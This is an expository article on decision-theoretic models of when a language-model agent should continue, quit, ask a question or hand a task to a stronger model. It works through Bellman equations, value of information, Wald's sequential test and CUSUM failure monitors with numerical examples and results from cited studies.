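# When an agent should continue, quit or ask for help: decision-theoretic models and how learned agents depart from them

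## What is an agent deciding when a task goes badly?

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, with a language model choosing each step. The model only reads and writes text, so it relies on other software, called the harness, to open files or run tests. When the model's output requests a tool, such as a command line, a code editor or a web search, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also enforces a budget, which is a cap on time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to end, and its prefix is the part that has happened so far.

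Suppose an agent is repairing a bug, and after thirty steps it has rewritten two files but the tests still fail. It can continue with the repair, or first run a check, such as a small test of whether the suspected cause is the real one. It can switch to a different approach within the same run, or make a clean restart, which means abandoning the run and starting again from the original files. It can ask for help, either by asking its user a question or by escalation, which means handing the whole task to a stronger model or a person. It can also quit and report that it failed, or declare the task finished, which makes sense only if the repair probably works. The harness can make some of these choices too, for instance by ending every run after a fixed number of steps.

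Mathematicians study choices of this kind under the name of optimal stopping. The subject began in statistics, with Abraham Wald's work of 1945 on how to test a hypothesis while the data are still coming in. As the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* recounts, Snell separated the problem from its statistical setting in 1952, and papers by Chow and Robbins in the 1960s set off its rapid growth. The standard examples are homely ones: when to accept an offer for a house, or when to stop proofreading a manuscript and send it to the printer. (The textbook points out that the proofreading problem is also the problem of when to stop testing software.)

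### The stopping problem and its equation

*Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations whose joint probabilities are known and a reward for stopping after each one. A stopping rule specifies, at every point, whether to stop or continue. The only restriction is that the decision to stop after the tenth observation may depend on the first ten but not on later ones. An agent must therefore decide from the run so far. "Stop just before the run goes wrong" is not a stopping rule, because it requires knowing what happens next.

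To apply this to an agent, one has to specify four things. The state is whatever in the prefix bears on the future: the condition of the files, the budget left, the probability that the present approach works. Each further step has a cost. Each way of ending the run has a reward. And each step brings some information, which moves the agent from one state to another with known probabilities. Write $x$ for the present state, $x'$ for the state after one more step, $c(x)$ for the cost of that step, and $R(x)$ for the most that the agent can get by stopping now. The value $V(x)$ of being in state $x$, if the agent chooses well from there on, satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

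$$V(x) = \max\{\,R(x),\; -c(x) + \mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x]\,\}$$

The value $V$ is the larger of what the agent gets by stopping and what it can expect to get by taking one more step, net of that step's cost. The second quantity is the continuation value. $V$ appears on both sides of the equation because the agent again makes a good choice after the next step, and that choice may be to stop.

The stuck agent's seven options fit into these two branches. Quitting, escalating, restarting and declaring the task finished all end the current run, so $R(x)$ is the value of the best of them. The value of restarting is the expected value of a fresh run. The value of declaring the task finished is the reward for success times the probability that the work is right, minus any harm from handing over wrong work. Checking and switching approach are both forms of continuing. Checking changes what the agent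 knows but not the state of the task. If several approaches are available, the agent must also choose among them.

QuantEcon's *Optimal Stopping*, a textbook chapter on dynamic programming, applies the same equation (with a discount for delay, which hardly matters in a run of minutes or hours) to a firm that can either keep trading or sell its assets for scrap. The firm should close when its continuation value falls below the scrap value. The chapter also proves that a firm with the option to close is worth at least as much as one without it, because a firm with that option can still choose never to use it. So permission to quit cannot make an agent worse off if it quits only when it should. An agent that quits at the wrong moments produces false aborts, which are runs that would have succeeded if they had continued.

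### A worked example

Suppose success is worth 100 and quitting is worth 0. The agent has an approach that is sound with probability 0.3. Once finished, the approach succeeds if it is sound and fails otherwise. The first step costs 10 and shows for certain whether the approach is sound, though real checks are seldom this conclusive. Finishing costs a further 40.

The agent can take the first step and quit if the result is bad. It then spends 10 for a 0.3 chance of reaching a position worth 100 − 40 = 60, and gains 8 on average. If it instead commits now to seeing the approach through, it spends 50 for a 0.3 chance of 100 and loses 20 on average. An agent that considered only full commitment would therefore give up.

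The agent could also ask for help, perhaps from a stronger model. This help is worth 10 after subtracting its price, whether the agent asks now or after the diagnostic step.

| Plan | Expected worth |
|---|---|
| Commit now to finishing | 0.3 × 100 − 50 = −20 |
| Quit now | 0 |
| Look first, quit on bad news | −10 + 0.3 × 60 = 8 |
| Ask the helper now | 10 |
| Look first, ask on bad news | −10 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 15 |

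An agent that compared only "look, then quit" with "ask" would ask straight away, because asking is worth 10 and looking then quitting is worth 8. The best plan is to take the diagnostic step first and keep the option of asking afterwards. Asking at once is better only if the helper is worth more than about 26.7.

The gap between the first plan and the third is 28, and it comes entirely from being able to decide later with more information. In seven cases out of ten, the agent saves the 40 it would have wasted on finishing an unsound approach, and 0.7 × 40 = 28. This part of the continuation value is called the option value of waiting. It doesn't depend on success becoming more likely. The diagnostic step moves the agent's success estimate to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7, so its average stays at 0.3. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, explains the point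 with share prices. Even if the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price, an option to buy the share has value because its owner can see how the price moves before deciding whether to buy.

The same arithmetic applies to research funding. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, asked whether the United States government should subsidise the development of liquid fuel from coal. They thought the government should ask whether the technology looked good enough to justify a further look, rather than the usual question of whether to launch a crash programme. In their base case, a 10-billion-dollar programme that could be cancelled at any point was worth continuing even if coal liquids looked likely to cost up to 11 dollars a barrel more than imported oil. Under an all-or-nothing decision, coal liquids would have had to look cheaper than imported oil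 by enough to repay the subsidy.

The value of information is the gain in expected outcome from learning something before deciding, and it is zero if the information could not change the decision. With no helper and no diagnostic result, the agent's best choice is to quit, which yields 0. If it already had the result, its expected outcome would be 0.3 × 60 = 18. The information is therefore worth 18, and the agent should get it if doing so reduces the outcome by less than that. With a helper available, the expected outcome is 10 without the result and 25 with it. The information is then worth only 15, because a wrong decision loses less. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives the example of a seismographic test in oil exploration. The test does nothing to the oil, and the well may look like a loss on present knowledge. A cheap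 test can still be worth buying, because the company will drill only if the result is encouraging.

These conclusions depend on the assumed probability of 0.3 that the approach is sound. The diagnostic step is worth taking if that probability is above one in six without a helper, or above one in five with one. If the true probability is 0.1, an agent that believes it is 0.3 will take a step it should have skipped. The theory takes such probabilities as given, but a real agent has to estimate them.

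### What the agent has already spent

If the news is bad, the agent has paid 10 without getting a payoff. Weitzman and colleagues warn against calling such money wasted, because the possibility of stopping early was the reason for going ahead. The 10 is now a sunk cost, which no present choice can recover, so it should not affect the next decision. The only costs in the Bellman equation are those still to come.

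Ignoring sunk costs can favor continuing as well as quitting, although people usually hear it as advice to quit sooner. Suppose an agent has spent 60 on a task worth 100 and learns that finishing, now certain to succeed, will take another 70. The total cost will be 130, so the project was a bad idea in hindsight. The agent should still finish, because finishing is worth 30 more than quitting.

Past spending can still matter because of what it reveals or what it has used up. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that in many situations people are rational to let past costs affect their behaviour, because those costs carry information, because reputations are at stake, or because money and time are limited. The first and last reasons clearly apply to agents. Wrong chains of reasoning by language models tend to be longer than right ones, as *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov,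 Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier work, so a long prefix should by itself slightly lower the estimated chance of success. Tokens already used also leave fewer for a restart.

Past spending can also be evidence for continuing. *Mnemonomics* (2011), an economics paper, traces the sunk-cost bias to limits of memory. It starts from the idea that people who have forgotten why they began a project can infer from a large past outlay that they once had good reason to think well of it. An agent whose harness has trimmed the early part of its prefix could be in a similar position. In all these cases, past spending enters the decision only through the state $x$, as a fact about the budget or a clue about the task, and not as a debt that success has to repay, though people often treat it that way.

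### Working backwards, and when one step ahead is enough

The Bellman equation defines the value of each state by the values of later ones, so the natural way to solve it is backward induction, which starts from the last decision. An agent's budget guarantees that there is one. In the example without a helper, the last decision comes after the diagnostic step. After good news, finishing is worth 60 and quitting 0, so that state is worth 60. After bad news, finishing is worth −40 and quitting 0, so that state is worth 0. Taking the diagnostic step is therefore worth −10 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 0 = 8. Quitting at the start is worth 0, so the agent takes the step.

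The calculation can't be done exactly unless a few numbers can summarize the history so far, because there are too many possible histories. If each observation can take ten values and the run has twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ histories, and the output of a single tool call can take far more than ten values. The simplest shortcut is to look one step ahead and compare stopping now with taking exactly one more step and then stopping.

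This rule can be wrong only when it leads the agent to stop. If taking one more step and then stopping is better than stopping now, continuing is right, because at least one plan that continues is better than stopping. In the diagnostic example, taking one step and then stopping has a net value of −10, so an agent following the rule quits at once and misses the plan worth 8. Looking two steps ahead corrects the mistake.

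The one-step rule is optimal when the problem is monotone, a condition due to Chow and Robbins. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent observes in between. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of the same textbook, proves that the rule is optimal in this case, also by backward induction. With one step left, the one-step comparison is exact. One stage earlier, if the rule favours stopping, it will also favour stopping at the next stage, so the value of going on is the value of taking one more step and then stopping, and the comparison is again exact. The same argument applies to each earlier stage, back to the present. The diagnostic example is not monotone because good news changes the rule's choice from stopping to going on.

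Proofreading satisfies this condition under suitable assumptions. Suppose the number of bugs in a program follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of rare events) with a mean of 12, and each review pass finds each remaining bug with probability one half. Each pass lowers the agent's payoff by 10, as does each bug left in. The first four passes find 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 bugs on average, which avoids losses of 60, 30, 15 and 7.5. The fourth pass isn't worthwhile and no later one can be, so the agent should stop after three.

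Looking only one step ahead works less well when selling a house. Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each costs 2 to wait for, and the seller can't return to a refused offer. A seller who looks one step ahead accepts anything above 48, because the next offer will average 50 and cost 2. The best rule is to hold out for at least 80, which yields 80 on average after waiting costs, compared with about 70 for the one-step rule. The problem isn't monotone, because a seller who refuses a good offer may get a poor one next and want to keep waiting.

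Which of these a language model in mid-task resembles depends on whether runs that look bad recover. Davidov and colleagues studied models that can abandon an answer partway through. Their rule stops an answer as soon as the expected reward from completing it falls below the reward for falling back on something else. Phi-3, a small open model, got 16% of the problems right on a set of olympiad-level mathematics questions. When the rule abandoned nine answers in ten, 64% of the remainder were right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tested.

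Their theoretical results are more limited. If a prefix that has fallen below the threshold can never rise back above it, the rule is at least as good as making the same comparison once, at a point chosen in advance. If prefixes can recover, the rule may do worse than one that waits, by at most the expected gain from the runs that would have recovered. This is because the rule values continuing as if the agent could not quit later. In the diagnostic example, it compares −20 for continuing with 0 for quitting, so the agent quits before taking the step that would have shown whether it should.

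## When should an agent hand over or ask a question?

In the worked example, help had a fixed value of 10, but its actual value depends on how often the helper succeeds, what the helper costs and how much harm a wrong answer does. Shaikh includes these quantities in a model of a common arrangement, in which a small, cheap language model starts a task and can pass it to a larger, more expensive one.

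### The finish-or-hand-over threshold

The weak agent has taken $t$ of the $T$ steps that a full answer needs, and each further step costs $\kappa$. Its success estimate is $b$. The helper is right with probability $q$ and costs $\gamma$ to call, and a wrong final answer costs $L$, whoever gives it. Handing over now costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$ on average. Finishing alone costs $(T-t)\kappa + (1-b)L$. Handing over is the cheaper of the two when

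$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

An agent should hand over more readily when the helper is reliable, when the penalty for calling it is small, when the penalty for errors is large, and when much of the work is still to do. In Shaikh's main simulation, an answer takes 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.002 for each. The helper is right nine times in ten, and the penalties are 0.15 for calling it and 1 for an error. After the first step, the agent should hand over if its chance of being right is below 0.828. This threshold falls to 0.75 at the last step.

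This rule compares only two plans and leaves out a third, which is to take one more step and then decide. To include it, write $V_t(b)$ for the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards. This is the Bellman equation again, with costs in place of rewards and so a minimum in place of a maximum:

$$V_t(b) = \min\{\,\gamma + (1-q)L,\; \kappa + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b') \mid b]\,\}$$

At the last step the agent must either hand over or answer, so $V_T(b) = \min\{\gamma + (1-q)L,\ (1-b)L\}$, and the earlier values follow by backward induction. Suppose the agent is one step from the end with $b = 0.7$, and the last step will move its estimate to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. Handing over now has an expected loss of 0.25. If the agent takes the step, it will answer if the estimate rises to 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.1, and hand over if it falls to 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. The average,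 including the loss from taking the step, is 0.177, so the agent should continue, although under the simple rule it would hand over at any estimate below 0.752.

Shaikh proves that the optimal rule still has a simple form. Each step has a cutoff, and the agent hands over if its success estimate $b$ is at or below it. The cost of handing over doesn't depend on $b$. The expected cost of continuing never rises with $b$, because an agent with a higher estimate now will tend to have a higher one after the next piece of evidence, and a higher estimate at the end means a lower expected cost. So if continuing is better than handing over at one estimate, it is also better at every higher estimate. The proof assumes that the evidence at different steps is independent once the eventual outcome is fixed, which is false of real model output, as Shaikh says.

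The cutoffs need not rise or fall steadily over the run. Two forces act on them. Early in a run there are many steps left to pay for, which favours handing over, but there is also more evidence still to come, which favours waiting. With steps at 0.002 the second force wins: the optimal cutoff starts at 0.02, creeps up to 0.08, and jumps to 0.75 at the last step, when there is nothing more to learn. With steps at 0.02 the cutoff is close to 1 for the first twenty steps, drops to about 0.20 near step 37 and then rises again. At step 20 the remaining work would cost 0.40 and the helper only 0.25, so even an agent certain of success should hand over. (An agent that followed this second schedule would almost never reach step 37, so its later part matters only for runs that somehow got there.)

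### What waiting was worth in the simulation

Shaikh simulated 40,000 tasks, and the weak agent could solve about 60% of them. The last column below shows the total cost of errors, computation and calls to the helper.

| Rule | Right answers | Computing and calls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Always hand over | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Simple threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
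| Finish every answer, then decide (tuned) | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| One constant cutoff (tuned) | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal rule | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The simple rule handed over 68% of the tasks, and 62% after a single step, because its first threshold of 0.828 is far above the agent's starting estimate of 0.6. The optimal rule handed over 40%. Most of the improvement comes from waiting at all. The exact schedule adds very little, because a single cutoff tuned by trial did almost as well as the full dynamic programme.

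The optimal rule's 96% is higher than the helper's 90%, but Shaikh doesn't treat this difference as important. In the simulation, the helper is assumed to be equally good at every task, so it fails one easy task in ten. The weak agent therefore gains by keeping the easy tasks.

A small test with real models used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, on 257 short programming tasks. The version with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of them and the 7-billion version solved 80.9%. Shaikh stopped the small model as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 0.5 and handed the task to the large one. This happened on 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and 74.7% of the final answers were right. Stopping midway used 14,841 tokens, slightly fewer than the small model used alone. A rule that let the small model finish every answer before any handover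 needed 21,273 tokens to reach about the same accuracy. These counts treat tokens from the two models as equal, but the large model has almost five times as many parameters, so the extra accuracy still took extra computation. The test also used one constant cutoff, so it did not evaluate the dynamic programme.

### Quitting for a fixed reward

Davidov and colleagues use one number to represent everything about the helper. They treat quitting as an extra action, available at every token, with a fixed reward $r$ for whatever happens next, such as a refusal or a transfer to a person. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the value of continuing is the probability that the answer will be right. The rule described earlier quits when that probability falls below $r$. With $L = 1$ and no penalty per step, $r$ equals Shaikh's $q - \gamma$, and the two simple rules are the same.

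They prove that, given exact probabilities, the rule does at least as well on average as either never quitting or always quitting. They also prove that it is optimal if the underlying model is already the best possible one. But that condition removes the difficulty, because a model that always wrote the best available answer would have the same prospects at every word, so waiting would provide no new information.

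Real models do get new information about their chance of success as they reason. Suppose quitting is worth 0.5, the current chance of success is 0.4, and further reasoning will move that chance to 0.8 or 0 with equal probability. Under the rule, the agent quits and gets 0.5. If it waits, it gets 0.8 half the time and quits for 0.5 the other half, which averages 0.65. Because this decision model has no penalty for using tokens, an agent with exact estimates would never do worse by waiting until its answer was almost complete. Quitting early saves computation, but the objective doesn't count that.

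The rule did so well in experiments partly because Davidov and colleagues chose whatever cutoff produced a given rate of quitting, much as Shaikh tuned the constant cutoff, instead of setting it equal to the worth of the fallback. On the olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math got 43% right without quitting. When the rule abandoned nine answers in ten, 91% of the rest were right, against 75% for the best competing method.

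Those percentages leave out the correct answers lost by quitting. Qwen would have solved 43 of every 100 problems without the rule, but solved about 9 with it. Quitting at that rate beats never quitting only if each abandoned problem is worth at least 0.38 of a correct answer to whoever takes it over. For Phi-3, which would have solved only 16 of every 100 and solved about 6 with the rule, the figure is 0.11. A weak model should therefore quit more readily than a strong one if both hand over to the same helper. Davidov and colleagues name the fixed reward as a limitation of their framework, since a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

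### Asking a question and carrying on

Handing over ends the agent's part in the task, whereas an agent that asks a question resumes with better information and can still hand over later. A question therefore counts as a form of continuing in the Bellman equation, like the diagnostic step in the worked example. The agent should ask only if the value of the information exceeds the burden of asking, so a low success estimate is not a sufficient reason by itself.

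*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out when to act, ask or do nothing for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It should do nothing if that probability is below a lower cutoff, open the calendar if it is above an upper one, and ask if it is in between. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that asking always reveals which is right but subtracts 0.25 from the value. Then LookOut should ask when the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question subtracts 0.45, the range shrinks to 0.45–0.55. If a question subtracts more than 0.5, LookOut should never ask.

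*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to language models. The model lists what the user might want, with probabilities, and generates possible answers to each candidate question. It then computes how much each question would improve its best action on average. If the largest gain exceeds the penalty for asking, it asks that question; otherwise it acts. The paper compares this rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passes a set level, both tuned for each penalty. In a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best tuned method was a confidence level of 0.9 at the lowest penalty, five questions at a middle penalty, and no questions at the highest. The calculated rule adjusted to each penalty without tuning, and at the middle penalty it scored 5.01 against the best tuned method's 3.65.

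It lost at the two highest penalties for asking, and at the highest it scored −0.96, where asking nothing would have scored 0. A rule that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty can't do worse on average than asking nothing, provided its probabilities are right. So apart from chance, the loss must come from the model overestimating how useful its questions were.

Sometimes the user will correct a wrong guess anyway, so the agent should compare the loss from asking with the expected loss from guessing. Suppose a question has a loss of 2 for the user, correcting a wrong guess has a loss of 5, and the agent's best guess is right with probability 0.7. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of 1.5, so the agent should not ask. If a wrong guess deleted files and had a loss of 50, the expected loss would be 15, and the agent should ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents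 via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes this comparison. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could correct answers afterwards, the value-of-information agent was the only method tested that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models did not make the trade-off well. GPT-5.4-mini asked very little once its reasoning effort was set above low, and seemed to use the extra reasoning to work out its answer.

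Both methods look only one question ahead, so they share the weakness of the one-step rule. If an agent needs two facts before its plan would change, they assign no value to asking for either fact alone.

Testing whether a question was worth asking usually requires someone's judgment. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this by using planning problems that a solver can solve exactly. It measures the value of a missing fact as the loss that can result from planning without it. As controls, the benchmark includes facts that don't change the best plan.

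Asking a series of questions is also a stopping problem, because the agent must decide when to "stop asking and start acting" (Liu and Gottron, *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*). In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied this decision using simulated medical interviews, in which a separate model attempts a diagnosis from the conversation so far. Each further question multiplies the reward by a factor of at most 1. If that factor is 0.95 and a diagnosis made now would be right with probability 0.60, one more question is worth asking only if it raises that probability above about 0.63.

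They looked for points where a single exchange raised the diagnostic success rate by at least 50%, and paired each conversation with a copy that had an uninformative exchange in its place. They then trained a small model to stop after the informative exchange and continue after the uninformative one. Before this training, the model rarely stopped, however much the patient had revealed. Ordinary training on examples taught it to stop when the conversation was long, whatever it contained. In the example conversations the paper plots, the model trained on the pairs stopped where the diagnosis became possible. On skin conditions, which the training had not covered, its advantage was smaller, but the original model and the one given ordinary training did worse than asking a fixed number of questions.

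The medical labels train the model to stop when the diagnosis is probably right and to continue when it is probably wrong. An agent should also stop, and hand over, when further questions would never settle the diagnosis, but the labels don't train it to do so.

### Scarce, slow and fallible help

Interruptions disrupt people more at some times of day than at others. To decide when a computer should alert someone to a new email, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) compares the harm of interrupting, averaged over what the person may be doing, with the harm of leaving the message until the person would have looked anyway. The same comparison works for an agent's question. Suppose each minute of waiting loses 0.5 units of value and the user will check on the agent in ten minutes. An immediate answer saves 5 units, so an interruption that loses 8 is not worth it.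 Two such questions together would save 10 units, so if one interruption for both loses 9, the agent should send them together.

When reviewers' time is scarce, handing over one run can also keep another from getting help. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of three failing runs, and would raise their chances of success by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Helping the first run means giving up a gain of 0.5 on the second, and helping either of the others means giving up a gain of 0.6 on the first. $\gamma$ should include that loss as well as the reviewer's time. The right cutoff for one run then depends on how much the reviewer would help the others. An agent that sees only its own task can't work out that cutoff, though the harness might be able to.

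Slow help is worth less because the agent keeps committing itself to a course of action in the meantime. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this by removing a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplying it at a fixed point in the run. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents solved 80% with full instructions and 40% when part of the goal was missing. Supplying the missing part after 10% of the run raised success to 78%, but supplying it after 30% raised it only to 50%, and after 70% it made no difference. Supplying a missing input, such as which data source to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway through the run, but at 90% it was worse than never supplying it (25% against 33%). In code repair, however, supplying a missing constraint at 90% still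 raised success from 56% to 68%. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

By these figures, an agent that asks about its goal at 10% of the run and gets the reply at 30% gains 10 percentage points, instead of the 38 it would gain from an immediate reply, unless it stops work while it waits. An agent that expects slow replies must therefore ask before it has much evidence of trouble. The models that Gulati and colleagues tested did not ask this early when they were free to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

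A helper may fail on the same tasks as the agent. A low success estimate can mean that the agent is weak or that the task is hard for everyone, and only the first is a reason to hand over. In Shaikh's coding test, the larger model solved about 96% of the tasks that the smaller model had solved, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the smaller model had failed.

Suppose an error costs 1, help costs 0.15, and the helper's chance of success depends only on whether the small model would have succeeded. At the last step, a rule that uses the helper's average reliability of 0.81 hands over when the small model's estimated chance of success is below 0.66. Using the two separate rates raises the cutoff only to 0.68, but it reduces the expected gain from passing on a certain failure from 0.66 to 0.41. If help costs 0.60, the first rule still hands over below 0.21, although no task is now worth handing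 over. Both models failed the other 43 tasks. The best choice there was to quit and report failure, an option that Shaikh's model does not include.

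## How much evidence of failure justifies stopping a run?

Successful runs also contain failed commands and wrong guesses, so a few bad steps don't prove that a run will fail. Stopping too soon produces false aborts, but waiting for certainty wastes steps on runs that will fail anyway. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gave the standard method for decisions of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test.

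### Wald's test

The test compares two hypotheses about the source of the observations. Suppose that steps fail 30% of the time in a healthy run and 60% of the time in a doomed one, independently of each other. A failed step is then twice as likely in a doomed run as in a healthy one, and a good step is only 0.57 times as likely. Multiplying these factors gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the whole sequence is if the run is doomed. In practice it is easier to add their logarithms:

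$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(\text{step } i \mid \text{doomed})}{P(\text{step } i \mid \text{healthy})}$$

Each failed step adds 0.69 to a running total, and each good step subtracts 0.56. The harness aborts the run if the total reaches an upper boundary, accepts the run as healthy if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for another step.

The boundaries follow from two error rates: $\alpha$, the chance of aborting a healthy run, and $\beta$, the chance of missing a doomed one. Let $B$ be the likelihood ratio at which the harness aborts. Every sequence that ends in an abort is at least $B$ times as probable in a doomed run as in a healthy one. Summed over all such sequences, this means that $1-\beta$ is at least $B\alpha$. The same reasoning applies to the lower boundary, and treating both inequalities as equalities gives Wald's approximate formulas:

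$$\text{upper} = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the upper boundary is ln 18 ≈ 2.89 and the lower one is about −2.25. Four straight failures give 2.77, just short of the upper boundary, and a fifth raises the total to 3.47, which crosses it. Five failures and one good step give 2.91, which is just enough to cross it.

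In a doomed run, the total rises by an average of 0.19 per step. It ends near 2.89 in nine out of ten doomed runs and near −2.25 in the rest, for an average of 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.19 gives an average test length of about 12 steps. The test takes about 11 steps in a healthy run, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 25 in either case. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes, calls this unexpectedly strong, because one might have hoped that a test could be faster on doomed runs if it were slower on healthy ones. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed, and that each of the two hypotheses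 fully specifies their distribution.

The likelihood ratio usually jumps past the boundary instead of landing on it. After five straight failures, it is 32, while the boundary is 18. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that, because of this overshoot, Wald's approximate boundaries don't guarantee both error rates. They guarantee only that the two rates add up to no more than $\alpha + \beta$. Setting the boundaries on the likelihood ratio at $1/\alpha$ and $\beta$ does guarantee both. In the example, this raises the upper boundary on the log-likelihood ratio to ln 20 ≈ 3.00. Five straight failures still cross it, but five failures and one good step no longer do.

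### Costs and prior odds

Rates of 5% and 10% are conventions. In the Bayesian version of the test, the boundaries depend on the loss from each observation, the loss from each kind of error and the prior probability that the run is doomed. Suppose that aborting a healthy run loses 60 and finishing a doomed one wastes 20. A harness that had to decide now should abort if the odds of doom exceed 60 to 20, or 3 to 1. These odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If half of all runs are doomed, the ratio must exceed 3, which takes two failures in a row. If one run in four is doomed, the ratio must exceed 9, which takes four, and if one in ten is doomed, it must exceed 27, which takes five. It therefore takes fewer failures to justify stopping a weak agent, whose runs are more often doomed, than a strong one.

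The harness can also wait for more evidence before deciding. At odds of exactly 3 to 1, aborting and continuing to the end both lose 15 on average. Watching one more step uses up 1 of the 20 if the run is doomed, but aborting only if that step fails lowers the expected loss to about 11. The harness should therefore require odds above 3 to 1 before it aborts. *A Problem that stumped Milton Friedman*, a notebook on Wald's problem, solves the full decision problem with dynamic programming, and the solution again has two boundaries.

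Wald's upper boundary is constant, but for an agent run it should rise over time, because stopping later saves less. If stopping a doomed run would save only 5, the odds of failure must exceed 12 to 1 to justify it. The lower boundary has little use. A factory inspector accepts a batch early to save on inspections, but an agent has to take its steps anyway to do the work, so the harness gains almost nothing by no longer monitoring the run. It can therefore drop the lower boundary and abort only if the likelihood ratio reaches $1/\alpha$.

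### Correlated steps and late failures

An agent's steps are rarely independent, because one mistake can cause many failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the original error in 95 failed runs. In 74 of them, the agents kept reusing a wrong belief or plan. Suppose that, after one failed step, the next fails with probability 0.6 in a healthy run and 0.8 in a doomed one. Each further failure then multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.33, and the ratio reaches 18 only after nine straight failures. A harness that still aborted after five would stop 3.9% of healthy runs at their fifth step, compared with 0.24% if failures were independent.

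According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the inequalities relating Wald's boundaries to the error probabilities still hold for dependent observations if the likelihood ratio is correct for the whole sequence, but the formulas for the test's average length do not.

The hypotheses are also too simple. A run that fails at 45% of its steps fits neither of them, so its total barely drifts. The test takes about 17 steps on average to end and aborts such a run about 44% of the time. In some problems, when the true value lies between the two hypotheses, the test takes longer on average than one of fixed length. Gary Lorden nearly minimised the worst average length by running two one-sided tests at once, each comparing one of the original hypotheses with a value in between.

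Failed steps may not be the right evidence either. In 25 of the 95 runs, the error began as a fabrication, such as a made-up file path passed to a tool that then reported success. In 68 runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those. A monitor that checked for such contradictions might do much better than one that counted failed steps. But Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, and calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often similar contradictions appear in successful runs.

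A run can also start well and turn bad later. After twenty good steps the total is −11.2, and without a lower boundary it would take 21 straight failures to bring it up to 2.89. The standard remedy is a change-detection test called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is 0.69 for a failed step and −0.56 for a good one. With the boundary at 2.89, five straight failures now raise an alarm however well the run went before. But a healthy run gets many chances to produce a bad streak. False alarms occur about once every 130 healthy steps, so a healthy run of 50 steps has about a 30% chance of one. Long runs therefore need a higher boundary, which delays detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for a change in how each observation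 depends on those before it, which would also deal with correlation.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built CUSUM monitors from records of agents' steps, including outputs, tool calls and errors. A small model learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, and the monitor adds up how far each prediction misses, less an allowance for normal variation. On a public collection of agent runs, the monitor detected 51% of failures that continued for at least nine steps after the error began, compared with 17% for a method without memory. Neither method detected any failure in which the run ended within three steps. These made up 61% of failures, while only 7% lasted nine steps or more. With false alarms limited to 5%, the CUSUM monitor caught 4.8% of all failures, no better than raising alarms at random.

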